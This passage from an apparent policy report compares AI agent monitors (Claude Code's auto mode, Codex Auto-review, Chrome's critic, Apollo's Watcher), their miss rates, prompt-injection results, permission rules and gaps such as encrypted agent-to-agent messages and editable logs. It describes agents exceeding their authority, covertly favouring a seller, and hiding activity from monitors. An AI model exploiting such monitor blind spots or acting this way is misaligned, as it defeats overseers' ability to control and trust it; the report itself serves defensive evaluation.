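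The first step down the table has the strongest evidence, and a developer can take it alone. The last step, from a developer's other models to a rival's, matters most to the argument about ownership but has the least evidence. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families although Alibaba makes both, so their largest gains do not come only from rival developers' models. The best direct estimate of the last step's effect is 2 to 7 percentage points, from Kim and colleagues.

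A different brand name does not guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A customer who used one to monitor the other would have gained almost nothing from the second check.

### A strong related monitor or a weaker independent one

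Developers can reasonably reply that their own monitor may be so much better than the alternatives that it misses fewer harmful cases even with shared errors. This depends on both *q* and ρ. The table below uses invented values and assumes an agent whose restraint fails on 10% of harmful cases.

| Monitor | Fails on all harmful cases (q) | Correlation (ρ) | Agent and monitor both fail | Share of the agent's harmful actions missed |
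|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, same developer | 5% | 0.4 | 3.1% | 31% |
| Weak, independent | 40% | 0 | 4.0% | 40% |
| Middling, independent | 20% | 0 | 2.0% | 20% |
| Middling, rival developer | 20% | 0.2 | 4.4% | 44% |
| Strong, rival developer | 5% | 0.2 | 1.8% | 18% |

The developer's strong monitor fails less often than the weak independent one, so the reply can be correct. But the strong monitor's failure rate rises from 5% to 31% on the actions its own agent takes, and a fully independent monitor would do better with any failure rate below about 31%. Full independence is hard to find, since models from different companies share many errors. An error correlation of only 0.2 makes the middling monitor worse than the developer's.

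In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, without running them, and submitted a final version.

| Author | Reviewer | Failed programs repaired | Working programs broken | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | – | – | 91.4% |
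| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 | 89.7% |

Claude was the stronger programmer and the better reviewer of both models' work. GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Claude's failures than Claude did, and it broke four times as many working programs. On this evidence, a weaker rival is a poor replacement for a strong model's self-review, although a stronger rival may improve on it. Claude made 26 repairs and GPT-5.5 made 21, a small difference for 33 programs.

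The experiment measured whether programs were correct, not whether actions were harmful. The reviewers also rewrote the programs, whereas a monitor that could only raise flags would have raised false alarms in the cases where GPT-5.5 caused damage. A customer worried about a leak of patient records might accept 13 false alarms for a few more real catches, but GPT-5.5 made no additional catches in this experiment.

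A customer may be able to use both monitors. If the weak independent monitor in the invented example also made its errors independently of the developer's strong one, the two together would miss 40% of 31%, or about 12%, of the agent's harmful actions. Any single monitor in the table would miss more. The customer would have to pay for two monitors, deal with false alarms from both, and have access to another company's model.

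To decide, the customer needs to know how well the developer's monitor performs on the developer's own agent. In Anthropic's published figures, its monitor missed a larger share of the real cases from its own agents than of Apollo Research's artificial attacks. Shared errors could explain this, but the real cases may also have been harder to catch, and there were too few of them to rule out chance. A better test would compare the monitor's miss rates on equal numbers of harmful actions from the developer's agent and from other companies' agents, matched by type and difficulty, with both rates published.

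## Whose interests a monitor in a product serves

A customer who had those miss rates would still need to know whose permission is enough for a risky action. A monitor may detect that an action deletes a database, but it must also determine whether the user asked for the deletion and had the authority to approve it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published enough about one monitor to compare how they handle permission. Each monitor checks an action before the agent takes it and runs on a model from the company that built the agent.

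| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) | User Alignment Critic (Chrome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Usually Claude Sonnet 5, as of September 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, as of April 2026 | A model built with Gemini |
| Judges actions against | Anthropic's rules and what the user has authorised | A security policy and what the user has asked for | The user's stated goal |
| Who can change the rules | The user and the organisation, within Anthropic's template | The organisation, then the user | Google has not said |
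| Who learns of a refusal | The agent and usually the user | The agent, the user and, through logs, the organisation | The agent, and the user after repeated failures |
| Published miss rates | 17% of 52 real cases, 7% of artificial attacks | 0.7% to 9.8%, depending on the test | None |
| Published false alarm rate | 0.4% | None, but it refused 0.9% of requests in a sample of real use | None |

### Auto mode and the user's consent

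Auto mode's monitor reads the user's messages, most of the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision, and withholds tool output because it may contain instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page.

Anthropic also tested a version that read only the agent's commands. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for, so Anthropic let the monitor keep reading the user's messages. That choice favours loyalty to the user over competence at catching danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but took something the user had said as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

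Many of the default rules also depend on what the user has said. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which describes the product as of September 2026, the monitor stops the agent from proposing changes to another organisation's code unless the user named that destination. Users can also tighten the rules in conversation. If a user writes "don't push" (don't upload changes), the monitor blocks uploads that the defaults would allow, and the agent cannot lift the ban on its own judgment. The monitor finds such limits by rereading the conversation, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

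The monitor blocks some actions even when the user asks for them. For example, Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this can still leave auto mode or run the command personally, so the ban limits only what the agent may do at the user's request.

An organisation may have less control over its programmers than it expects. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a programmer can add an exception that overrides the organisation's softer kind of blocking rule. The organisation can prevent this only by putting the rule in its central permission settings.

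Anthropic keeps control over which model the monitor uses. It can switch models from its own servers or turn auto mode off temporarily. If an organisation bars its staff from using Sonnet 5, the monitor usually falls back on the agent's own model, which makes the two more likely to share errors. Few administrators who restrict the models their staff can use will realise that this can also change the monitor.

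When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, the user now sees a notification and can retry the action with manual approval from a list of recent refusals. In most sessions, though, the only reason given is "Blocked by classifier". A firm can see how often the monitor blocks actions, but it will struggle to work out which rule to change.

### Who gains from the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). One exception is the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-records privacy law, which still starts in manual mode.

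Making auto mode the default probably helps the many users who approve requests without reading them. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called the feature "arguably a regression" for people who approve each action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those careful users now have to notice the new default and change it. Anthropic also benefits, since an agent that rarely stops gets more done and makes the product more attractive. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

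Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the default but has weaknesses. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more trivial incidents in auto mode, its percentage will be lower even if the mode is no safer.

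besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a much worse result. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, worked on tasks where things it was allowed to touch sat next to things it was not. Of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, auto mode blocked 27 and let through 115 (81%). The published rates imply that 51 of the 142 never reached the monitor. The monitor missed 64 of the 91 that did (70%), and it flagged 22 of the 69 harmless actions it reviewed. The experimenters built the tasks to probe the boundary of permission, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. They do suggest that the monitor is weakest at judging what the user has allowed, which is also where Anthropic found most of its own misses.

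### Auto-review and the organisation's policy

Codex agents normally work in a sandbox that limits which files and networks they can reach. Auto-review judges only the agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720 requests.

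Those seven refusals are about 1% of the requests but only 0.07% of all the actions. OpenAI publishes both kinds of figure, and a customer comparing products needs to know which one a company is quoting. Neither figure is a false alarm rate, because calculating one would require knowing which of the refused actions were harmless. Users' approvals cannot establish that if users often approve actions without reading them.

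Auto-review weighs the user's intent, the setting, a security policy and the likely damage. It approves risky actions that the user explicitly requested. Unlike auto mode's monitor, it reads the output of the agent's tools and can look up missing facts, but it does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

OpenAI has published the default policy along with the program's code, so customers can read the rules that apply to them. An organisation can replace the part of the policy meant for it. An individual user can also set a policy, but the organisation's takes precedence. If a bank and one of its programmers disagree, the monitor therefore serves the bank's interests, which seems right for the bank's systems and data.

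OpenAI controls the reviewing model. Daniel Vaughan's *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI replaced the model's fixed name in the program's code with a label, codex-auto-review, which the company manages through remote settings. This seems to let OpenAI change the model behind the label without the customer doing anything. A new model could improve the monitor, but it could also make a customer's earlier tests obsolete.

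Auto-review missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far in trying to help. For prompt injection, where text planted by an attacker hijacks the agent, OpenAI's main figure is a miss rate of 0.7%. That figure covers attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The miss rate rose to 9.8% when the researchers added destructive deletions and tampering with data. The researchers say Auto-review allowed most of these cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and they often agreed with that judgment, though customers who lost the data might not. OpenAI's testers also found cases in which Auto-review could be misled, and the company says it offers no guarantee of security.

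Customers can check much of what Auto-review has done. Codex keeps the review records on the user's computer by default, and organisations can export approval decisions to their own logging systems. OpenAI also supplies activity logs to its enterprise and education customers through its compliance service. Auto-review is optional in the desktop app. Users must switch it on in the settings before they can choose it, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions.

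Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare how well the two products resisted prompt injection in July 2026. The firm made 720 attempts on each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42, or 5.83%, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average, so auto mode's monitor had almost no attacks to stop that the models didn't already resist. Without Auto-review, 137 attacks, or 19.03%, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review appears to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The comparison shows a large difference between the agents but hardly tests which monitor is better. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the result.

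### Chrome's critic and the user's goal

Google's critic has the simplest standard: it vetoes any step the browsing agent plans that does not serve the user's stated goal. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the critic receives only a description of each planned step and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. After a veto, the agent plans again, and it can hand control back to the user if it keeps failing.

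As written, this standard is the closest to the user's wishes, but customers know the least about how well Google's critic applies it. Parker gives no miss or false alarm rates and does not say who can switch the critic off. Google pays up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate breaches in the agent's security boundaries, so outsiders have a reason to look for ways an attacker could harm the user. They have little reason to look for harm caused by Google's own interests, because a purchase that quietly favoured Google would not obviously count as a breach.

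Parker's design for Google's browsing agent would hide embedded content from sites unrelated to the task, and his example is a banner ad. A sceptic might expect the agent to pay attention to ads, because Google earns most of its revenue from advertising. However, the first version Google built controlled only the sites on which the agent could act, and left out the separate limit on what it could read.

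As further protection for users, the agent shows its steps in a log as it works and is supposed to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message. Google notes that employees signed in to Chrome are subject to their organisation's rules on access, so the user's goal is not the only one that counts at work.

### Where the user stands in the hierarchy

Developers train the models behind such monitors to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guide to how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, gives Anthropic, the deploying business and the user different degrees of trust, roughly in that order. The order is not absolute, since a business may restrict what the model does for its users but may not turn the model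 against them.

The user's position changes when such a model works as a monitor. Suppose a programmer tells the agent to upload a file. The agent receives this as an instruction from its user, but the monitor receives it as part of a record to judge under the developer's instructions. The hierarchy does not require the monitor to obey the instruction, so the developer's template determines how much weight the user's words carry. In auto mode the template gives them a lot of weight, but Anthropic made that decision and could reverse it.

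A monitor that followed any instruction it found in the record would be useless, because the record contains text from the agent and from strangers as well as from the user.

When the reviewer in Codex refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one more try. Codex then adds a marker of the approval to what the reviewer reads and ranks it above an ordinary user message. The reviewer takes the approval into account when it checks the action again, but it can still refuse if the policy does not let users waive that kind of refusal.

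A model can give its developer's instructions top priority without favouring the developer's business. The Model Spec's 2025 edition tells models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own, and Anthropic's constitution says the company's interests should get no special weight when Claude informs or advises people. There is too little evidence on whether models favour their developers to confirm that training achieves this impartiality. These rules also apply only to the model. If an employee leaves a category of harm out of the monitor's template, even an impartial model that follows the template will not flag that harm.

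### A purchase within the user's limit

A monitor can correctly check an agent's actions against the user's stated goal and still miss that the agent is disloyal. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl imagined a shopping agent whose maker has a secret deal with a seller. Suppose a user asks this agent for a particular pair of shoes for under $100, and it buys them from that seller for $95, though another shop has them for $80. The purchase meets the request, so Chrome's critic, which receives only a description of the planned step, would seem to have no grounds for a veto. A monitor would need information about other shops' prices or the secret deal to object.

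Agency law, the law of people who act for others, deals with such conflicts mainly through disclosure. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of that law, an agent may act despite a conflict of interest if it deals fairly with the principal, the person it acts for, and the principal consents after learning the material facts from the agent. The agent must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know. If these duties applied here, they might allow the shopping agent's $95 purchase, but only if the company had told the user about the deal. They would also require the company to tell the user what a monitor finds, whereas the products above sometimes tell only the AI agent.

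Someone who owes this kind of loyalty, such as a trustee or a lawyer, is a fiduciary. Software cannot owe a duty, so a fiduciary duty would fall on the company that supplies the monitor. The argument for such a duty is that the user depends on the company. The user cannot inspect the model, did not write the template and often cannot find out why the monitor refused something, much as a client cannot check a lawyer's work. But a lawyer can decline a client whose interests conflict with another's, while an AI developer serves the user, the business that deploys the agent and, through its misuse rules, the public, so it cannot be fully loyal to each of them. A narrower duty would be easier to keep and to enforce. It would require the company to prevent its own commercial interests from affecting what the monitor flags, and to disclose any kind of action that it has set the monitor to ignore.

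An examiner could detect a secret preference without seeing the company's instructions. Suppose the examiner gives the agent 200 orders for which two sellers make equally good offers, and shuffles the offers in case the agent tends to pick whichever comes first. A neutral agent would choose each seller about 100 times, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

If the favoured seller gets 130 of the 200 orders, that is more than four standard deviations above the expected 100, which would almost never happen by chance. But each purchase would look fine on its own, so a monitor that judges one action at a time cannot find this pattern, however good its model is.

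Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar's *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* proposes removing the conflict rather than disclosing it. It argues for agents that users control, supported by public access to computing power, shared technical standards and market regulation. A user who also controlled the monitor could tell it to flag any purchase for which the agent had seen a cheaper equivalent. This would solve the problem of the shoes, but control does little for users who keep the defaults, as the dental-software firm probably will. Those users may benefit more from good defaults set by someone without a stake in the purchase.

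### When the user is the suspect

Misuse monitoring is meant to protect other people from users, who cannot change or waive its rules. Under policies the companies published in 2025, OpenAI kept API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, while Anthropic could keep conversations its systems flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years. OpenAI also announced in August 2025 that it might refer a case to the police if its human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

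A misuse monitor's mistakes also do more harm to the user. After a false alarm in auto mode, the agent usually tries something else, while a false alarm about misuse can make an organisation lose its access to the model. Because dangerous users are rare, even an accurate misuse monitor will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a million users are dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 of them while flagging only 0.1% of the others. It flags about 1,000 harmless users, so roughly 91% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Suspending them all automatically would protect the public but cut off many harmless customers, which is a reason to have a person review such cases first.

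Developers can learn about users from monitors meant to serve them. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode used sessions that its safety systems had flagged. OpenAI tracks how often users override Auto-review. Both companies used this information to evaluate their monitors, which benefits customers. Still, users may hesitate to overrule a mistaken refusal if they suspect that the developer is tracking overrides. A company could promise never to use a product monitor's findings against an account, but it would then have to ignore evidence of a serious crime. A promise limited to overrides and ordinary refusals would be easier to keep.

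### People the user could harm

A monitor that served only its user's interests would not protect other people from that user. If someone asked an agent to publish a former partner's medical records, a monitor that checked only whether the agent's actions served the user's stated goal would allow it. Chrome and similar products need other safeguards for such requests, and they have them. The law also limits the loyalty that human agents owe, since they have to follow only lawful instructions.

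Several of auto mode's default rules protect people other than the user. The monitor stops the agent from merging code that no human has approved, and from making changes on a shared computer cluster that could affect other users' work. It also stops the agent from copying personal data, such as customers' email addresses, into a description of a code change unless the user names both the data and the recipient. Because the user can lift this last rule, it protects customers more from a careless agent than from a malicious user. The user's colleagues and customers take no part in the conversation, so the rules cover their interests only if the developer or the employer includes them.

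This is a good argument for letting the developer set some rules that the user cannot waive, but it does not justify every such rule. Users should normally be able to approve an action that would harm only themselves, but their approval should not be enough if it would harm somebody else. A rule that protects only the developer's revenue or reputation is harder to defend, and the developer should at least disclose it, because users will otherwise assume that a refusal is meant to protect them or somebody else.

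### Three parties and one purchasing agent

Suppose the dental-software firm adds an agent to its booking software to order supplies for clinics. A large AI developer provides both the agent and its monitor. The clinic is the user, and the firm is the deploying business. One supplier pays the firm a $2 commission on every box of gloves.

| What the agent does | The clinic | The firm | The developer |
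|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 40 boxes of gloves a month at $46 from the firm's partner, when another supplier charges $41 | Wants an alert | Prefers silence | Has little at stake |
| Asks the supplier, on the clinic's instructions, to refund boxes that did arrive | Prefers silence | Wants an alert | May want an alert |
| Orders, on the clinic's instructions, far more sedative than a dental clinic could use | Prefers silence | Wants an early warning | Wants an alert |

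The gloves cost the clinic an extra $200 a month and earn the firm $80. If the firm has told the agent to use approved suppliers only, this would probably count as an ordinary restriction under both companies' hierarchies, since a business may sell from its own catalogue. A monitor that followed the hierarchy would therefore not flag the purchase. The agent should not lie if the clinic asks whether the gloves are the cheapest available, but a busy clinic may never ask. Disclosure would help both the clinic and the firm. If the clinic paid the firm an open fee of $100 a month to buy from the cheaper supplier, the clinic would save $100 and the firm would earn $20 more than from the commission.

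An alert to the clinic about the false refund would be pointless, because the clinic gave the instruction. The supplier bears the loss, and the firm's name is on the account. The firm should get this alert even if the clinic has asked for privacy.

The order for sedatives could lead to harm to people whom the developer, the firm and the clinic have never met. The developer would want to investigate and perhaps suspend access. If the firm has not given each clinic a separate identifier, a suspension could cut off all of the firm's clinics. The firm therefore wants to hear about the order before the developer acts, but the developer may fear that the firm would warn the clinic.

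No single list of alerts would suit all three parties. A workable rule would send each alert to whoever stands to lose from the action, or to someone able to protect them, and would not let anyone who gains from silence turn the alert off. The clinic would then hear about the gloves, the firm and the supplier about the refund, and the developer about the sedatives. The rule fails when the developer gains from silence, for example if the developer itself had the deal with the glove supplier, because the developer runs the monitor that sends the alerts.

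## What an outside monitor can see and what it depends on

A customer who does not want the agent's developer to run the monitor can buy one from another company. Apollo Research sells Watcher, a monitor for coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot. Watcher gives the customer more control than the monitors built into those products. But by default it runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it gets most of its information from the agents' own software.

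### How Watcher checks an action

If the dental-software firm installs Watcher, the installer adds hooks to Claude Code. A hook is a small program that the agent's software runs at a set moment, such as just before the agent uses a tool. When the agent is about to delete the shared branches, the hook sends the command to Watcher, and Claude Code waits for a response.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes checking an agent's actions in three stages. Fixed rules settle about 55% of actions, for example by letting the agent read files. A cheap model scores the rest from 1 to 10 for severity and passes on the suspicious ones, about 6% of all actions. A stronger model makes the final decision on those. Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000 in Apollo's day-to-day traffic. Other monitors read whole sessions in the background, looking for patterns that no single action would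 reveal.

To test Watcher, Apollo produced 1,965 actions by inserting failures of a chosen severity into records of real sessions. Watcher caught 92.9% of the most severe actions (levels 8 to 10) and blocked none of the harmless ones (levels 1 to 3). It added 3% to 5% to the agent's cost and 6% to 8% to its running time.

Watcher flagged every action at levels 9 and 10, so all its misses in the severe group were at level 8. If the three levels were equally common, it missed about 21% of the actions at that level. These misses are serious because level 8 includes cases where the agent is plausibly hijacked or deceptive. The two rates also leave out levels 4 to 7, where customers are most likely to disagree about what to block.

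In auto mode, Anthropic sets the balance between misses and false alarms. With Watcher, customers make that decision by choosing the score at which it blocks an action. A firm with irreplaceable data could lower the threshold and accept more interruptions.

### What Watcher receives

The table draws on Apollo Research's *Security* and Apollo Research's *Supported agents*, which document what Watcher records and which agents it can follow.

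| Material | Does Watcher receive it? |
|---|---|
| The programmer's requests and the agent's replies | Yes |
| The agent's commands and their results | Yes, where the hooks are running |
| Messages between Codex agents | Usually only the type, the task and the sender |
| The raw chain of thought | Apollo does not list it |
| Activations | No, they stay on the developer's servers |
| ChatGPT tasks that run in OpenAI's cloud | No |
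| Sessions in Claude Tag, another Anthropic product | No |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave customers summaries of their newest models' reasoning but not the raw text. A summary can leave out a sentence that a monitor would have flagged, and customers can't compare the summary with the original.

An outside monitor's lack of access to the agent's hidden reasoning may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI does not give that reasoning to Auto-review either. In the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor did much worse when it could see the reasoning. However, Apollo's monitors performed worse in tests when they could not see the agent's ordinary messages, which Anthropic withholds from auto mode's monitor. Apollo's test sessions may contain few messages written to persuade a monitor, so Apollo and Anthropic may each be right about the cases they tested.

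The encrypted messages could matter more. When one Codex agent gives another a task, Codex encrypts the instruction so that only the model's provider can read it. Watcher can still judge the second agent's actions and usually its final report. But if that agent does something harmful, the customer may not be able to find out whether another agent told it to. The messages that OpenAI's agents left each other for weeks before the Hugging Face breach were an important part of the evidence.

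Watcher also inherits gaps and errors from the agent's software. With Codex, it reviews in advance only the requests that Codex raises, and Apollo documents settings that let actions run without Watcher's review. If a programmer approves an action in Claude Code and then interrupts it, Claude Code reports the interruption the same way it reports a refusal. Watcher therefore records a refusal, even if the action had already changed some files.

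Apollo makes coverage easier to measure than developers usually do. Watcher keeps a short record of each Claude Code or Codex action that it saw but did not grade, with the reason. Each computer also reports every 15 minutes whether Watcher is switched on for each agent. A firm using Watcher can therefore estimate how much of its agents' work went unreviewed, at least on computers where it installed Watcher.

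### The argument for a separate layer

Each built-in monitor covers only its own supplier's agents, so a security team relying on these monitors would have to write the same rule separately for every product and check several places for alerts. The independent layer that Gartner expects large organisations to need would cover agents from several suppliers.

Companies that sell outside monitors often make this argument. Apollo Research's *Watcher* lists four advantages over auto mode and Auto-review: the same rules for every agent, one view of all sessions, models from more than one developer, and control by the security team. None of these concerns the developer's stake in whether an alert is raised. The first two would help a customer even if every developer were completely trustworthy. The last is a smaller difference than it sounds, because an employer can already set an Auto-review policy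 that overrides the programmer's.

Apollo may have reasons not to stress that stake. It works directly with the teams behind both built-in monitors, and in July 2026 it described a pilot test of auto mode it had run with Anthropic in *From Research to Product*. This work probably improves all three products, but it also gives Apollo relationships it could lose by criticising a developer harshly, although nothing suggests that it has held back.

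The third advantage, the mix of models, depends on how Apollo combines them. Apollo reports that GPT models tend to be too suspicious and that Claude models can rely too heavily on their own reasoning, but it publishes no figures for either. The default first model is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and Claude Opus 4.7 makes the final decision. So when Watcher checks Claude Code, the final decision comes from a model made by the agent's own developer.

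Watcher's two models also have to agree before it blocks an action that the fixed rules have not settled. If the first misses 5% of harmful actions and the second misses 10% of those it receives, together they miss

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

If either model could block an action alone and their errors were independent, they would miss only 0.5%, but the customer would pay for the stronger model on every action and get both models' false alarms. Apollo's sequence makes monitoring less expensive and reduces false alarms, but it protects less against misses than people may expect from two different models. Apollo tries to limit the problem by choosing a first model that sends too many actions to the second rather than too few, which leaves most of the risk of a miss with the second.

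### When the model behind the monitor changes

Apollo obtained its 92.9% result with GPT-5.6 Luna as the first model, but its documentation now lists GPT-6 Luna. The new model may well be better, but the published figure is for an earlier version of the monitor, so a customer who wants to know how the current one performs has to test it.

Grading also fails if the model it relies on becomes unavailable. A model can refuse a request because of its developer's content filters. Apollo names backup models for some of these refusals, but the grade fails if the backup refuses too. This is a problem for a security product because the monitor needs to read records of agents attacking servers, and those records are probably among the most likely to trigger a filter against hacking.

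A firm whose monitor loses its model would have to repeat its tests and probably choose new thresholds. Customers of OpenAI's Evals, a product for testing AI applications, face similar work. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) told them that it was winding down Evals and recommended another tool called Promptfoo. It gave instructions for rebuilding the tests by hand, warned that some scores might differ between the two systems, and said customers should validate any rebuilt grader before relying on it.

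### When a supplier ends access

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, announced in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor.

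OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed ending Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, the latest date its contract allowed, and ruled out giving Cursor any future models. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) puts more weight on the commercial effect, arguing that the decision makes access to models a tool of competition.

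Both accounts may be correct, and the practical risk to the maker of an outside monitor is the same either way. If one of OpenAI's rivals bought Apollo, OpenAI might stop supplying it with models, however good the monitor was. Some customers could still use OpenAI's models through their own accounts. IDC notes that programmers can still do this in Cursor with supported models. Customers who host Watcher themselves already supply their own account keys, but those who use Apollo's hosted service would presumably depend on Apollo's access.

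A developer's terms can restrict competitors even without a takeover. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product. That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, but had promised to keep allowing access for safety evaluations. A monitor sold as an alternative to auto mode might count as a competing product, or it might qualify for the same exception. Anthropic has cooperated with Apollo so far, but a written guarantee of access for monitoring would protect customers better than the developer's goodwill.

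### When somebody buys the monitoring company

On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo, which makes the tool OpenAI later recommended in place of Evals. Promptfoo's software tests AI agents for weaknesses before customers deploy them, and teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used it. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents, which would make OpenAI the supplier of the agents, the platform and the tests.

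In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the tool open source and to keep supporting models from many providers. OpenAI also pledged to keep the existing licence, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. These promises are valuable because anyone can read the code, keep an old version or develop it further. But neither company promised to manage Promptfoo separately from the teams that build agents, and the licence does not oblige Promptfoo's staff, 23 people at the time, to write new tests that OpenAI's agents would fail.

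Cisco's purchase of Galileo, which makes software for evaluating and blocking agents' actions, is a different kind of case. Cisco announced the deal on 9 April (Ashley 2026, *Cisco To Acquire Galileo*) and said the two companies would operate independently until it closed. It has since closed, and Splunk, a Cisco company, now sells the product as Splunk Agent Observability. Lin's *Splunk Observability + Galileo* describes plans for combining the products and doesn't promise independence after the sale.

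However, Cisco does not build the models behind Claude Code or Codex, so Galileo's customers may still have a monitor that is independent of those agents' developers. Galileo also has its own small evaluation models, called Luna-2, so it does not have to pay a leading developer to judge each action. Lin reports that it can intercept harmful output in under 200 milliseconds but gives no miss rates.

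OpenAI protected itself by writing into its contract with Cursor a right to cancel if Cursor changed owners. Customers of a monitoring company could ask for the same right, along with a copy of their records and settings in a format another monitor could use.

### Running the monitor on an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model lets others download it and run it on their own computers. A customer who does this can keep the same version for as long as necessary, and no company can change or withdraw it remotely. The agent's records also stay on the customer's computers. With Watcher's default models, by contrast, a firm that uses Claude Code has to send its source code to OpenAI as well as to Anthropic.

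The customer would install the model on its own server, connect the monitor to it, and test the setup on known harmful and harmless actions. Apollo lets large customers use self-hosted models, but warns that models other than its defaults are outside its tested configuration and may make Watcher perform worse. Apollo's published results do not show how much worse, so the customer would have to measure this itself.

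A server also costs money when it is idle. If one that can run a good enough model costs $3,000 a month (an invented figure), and a commercial monitor adds 3% to 5% to the cost of the agents, the server is cheaper only if the firm spends more than $60,000 to $100,000 a month on agents. A bank might spend that much, but the eight-person dental-software firm almost certainly does not.

A frozen monitor may eventually fail to follow what the agents are doing, because they will improve while it stays the same. Using an open-weight model also doesn't guarantee that the monitor's errors will be independent of the agents', since models from different companies share many errors.

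### Keeping the records

Even a good monitor is of limited use if somebody can change what it reads. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with a purchasing agent that writes a monthly report on its own exceptions. They give this arrangement the lowest grade because nothing ties the report to what happened. A company might have its internal auditors use a second agent from the same model family to check the logs held by the purchasing agent's provider. They give this arrangement the same overall grade because the two agents share so much, and an operator with access to the host computer could still rewrite the logs.

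Customers can store the records where neither the agent nor its developer can edit them. Customers who host Watcher themselves keep its records in their own database. They can add a network log, though it usually shows only where encrypted data went.

The customer can also make later changes to the log detectable. Each entry gets a hash, a short code computed from that entry and the hash before it, so changing an old entry alters every later hash. If the customer sends the newest hash to an outside party every hour, that party can detect changes to anything more than an hour old. This method only detects changes made after an entry is written, so it won't catch a false entry supplied by the agent's software.

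These records are sensitive and need careful storage. Watcher's can contain source code and any password the agent came across, and the customer's database keeps them indefinitely by default. Customers can set Watcher to delete most of a session's content after 7 to 365 days without activity. A short limit protects patients whose details appear in the record, but it can destroy evidence. Anthropic may have taken about three months to disclose the first of its agents' break-ins, and a 30-day limit would be too short for an incident like that.

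Some products collect much less. By default, Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, sends only metadata about coding sessions to its central service. The prompts, commands and results stay on the programmer's computer. This is sensible for privacy, but an investigator might need those details.

Users' records cannot cover work that an agent does on the developer's servers, and they are not neutral evidence when the user is the suspect. If a clinic orders its agent to claim a false refund, the supplier has little reason to trust a log that only the clinic controls.

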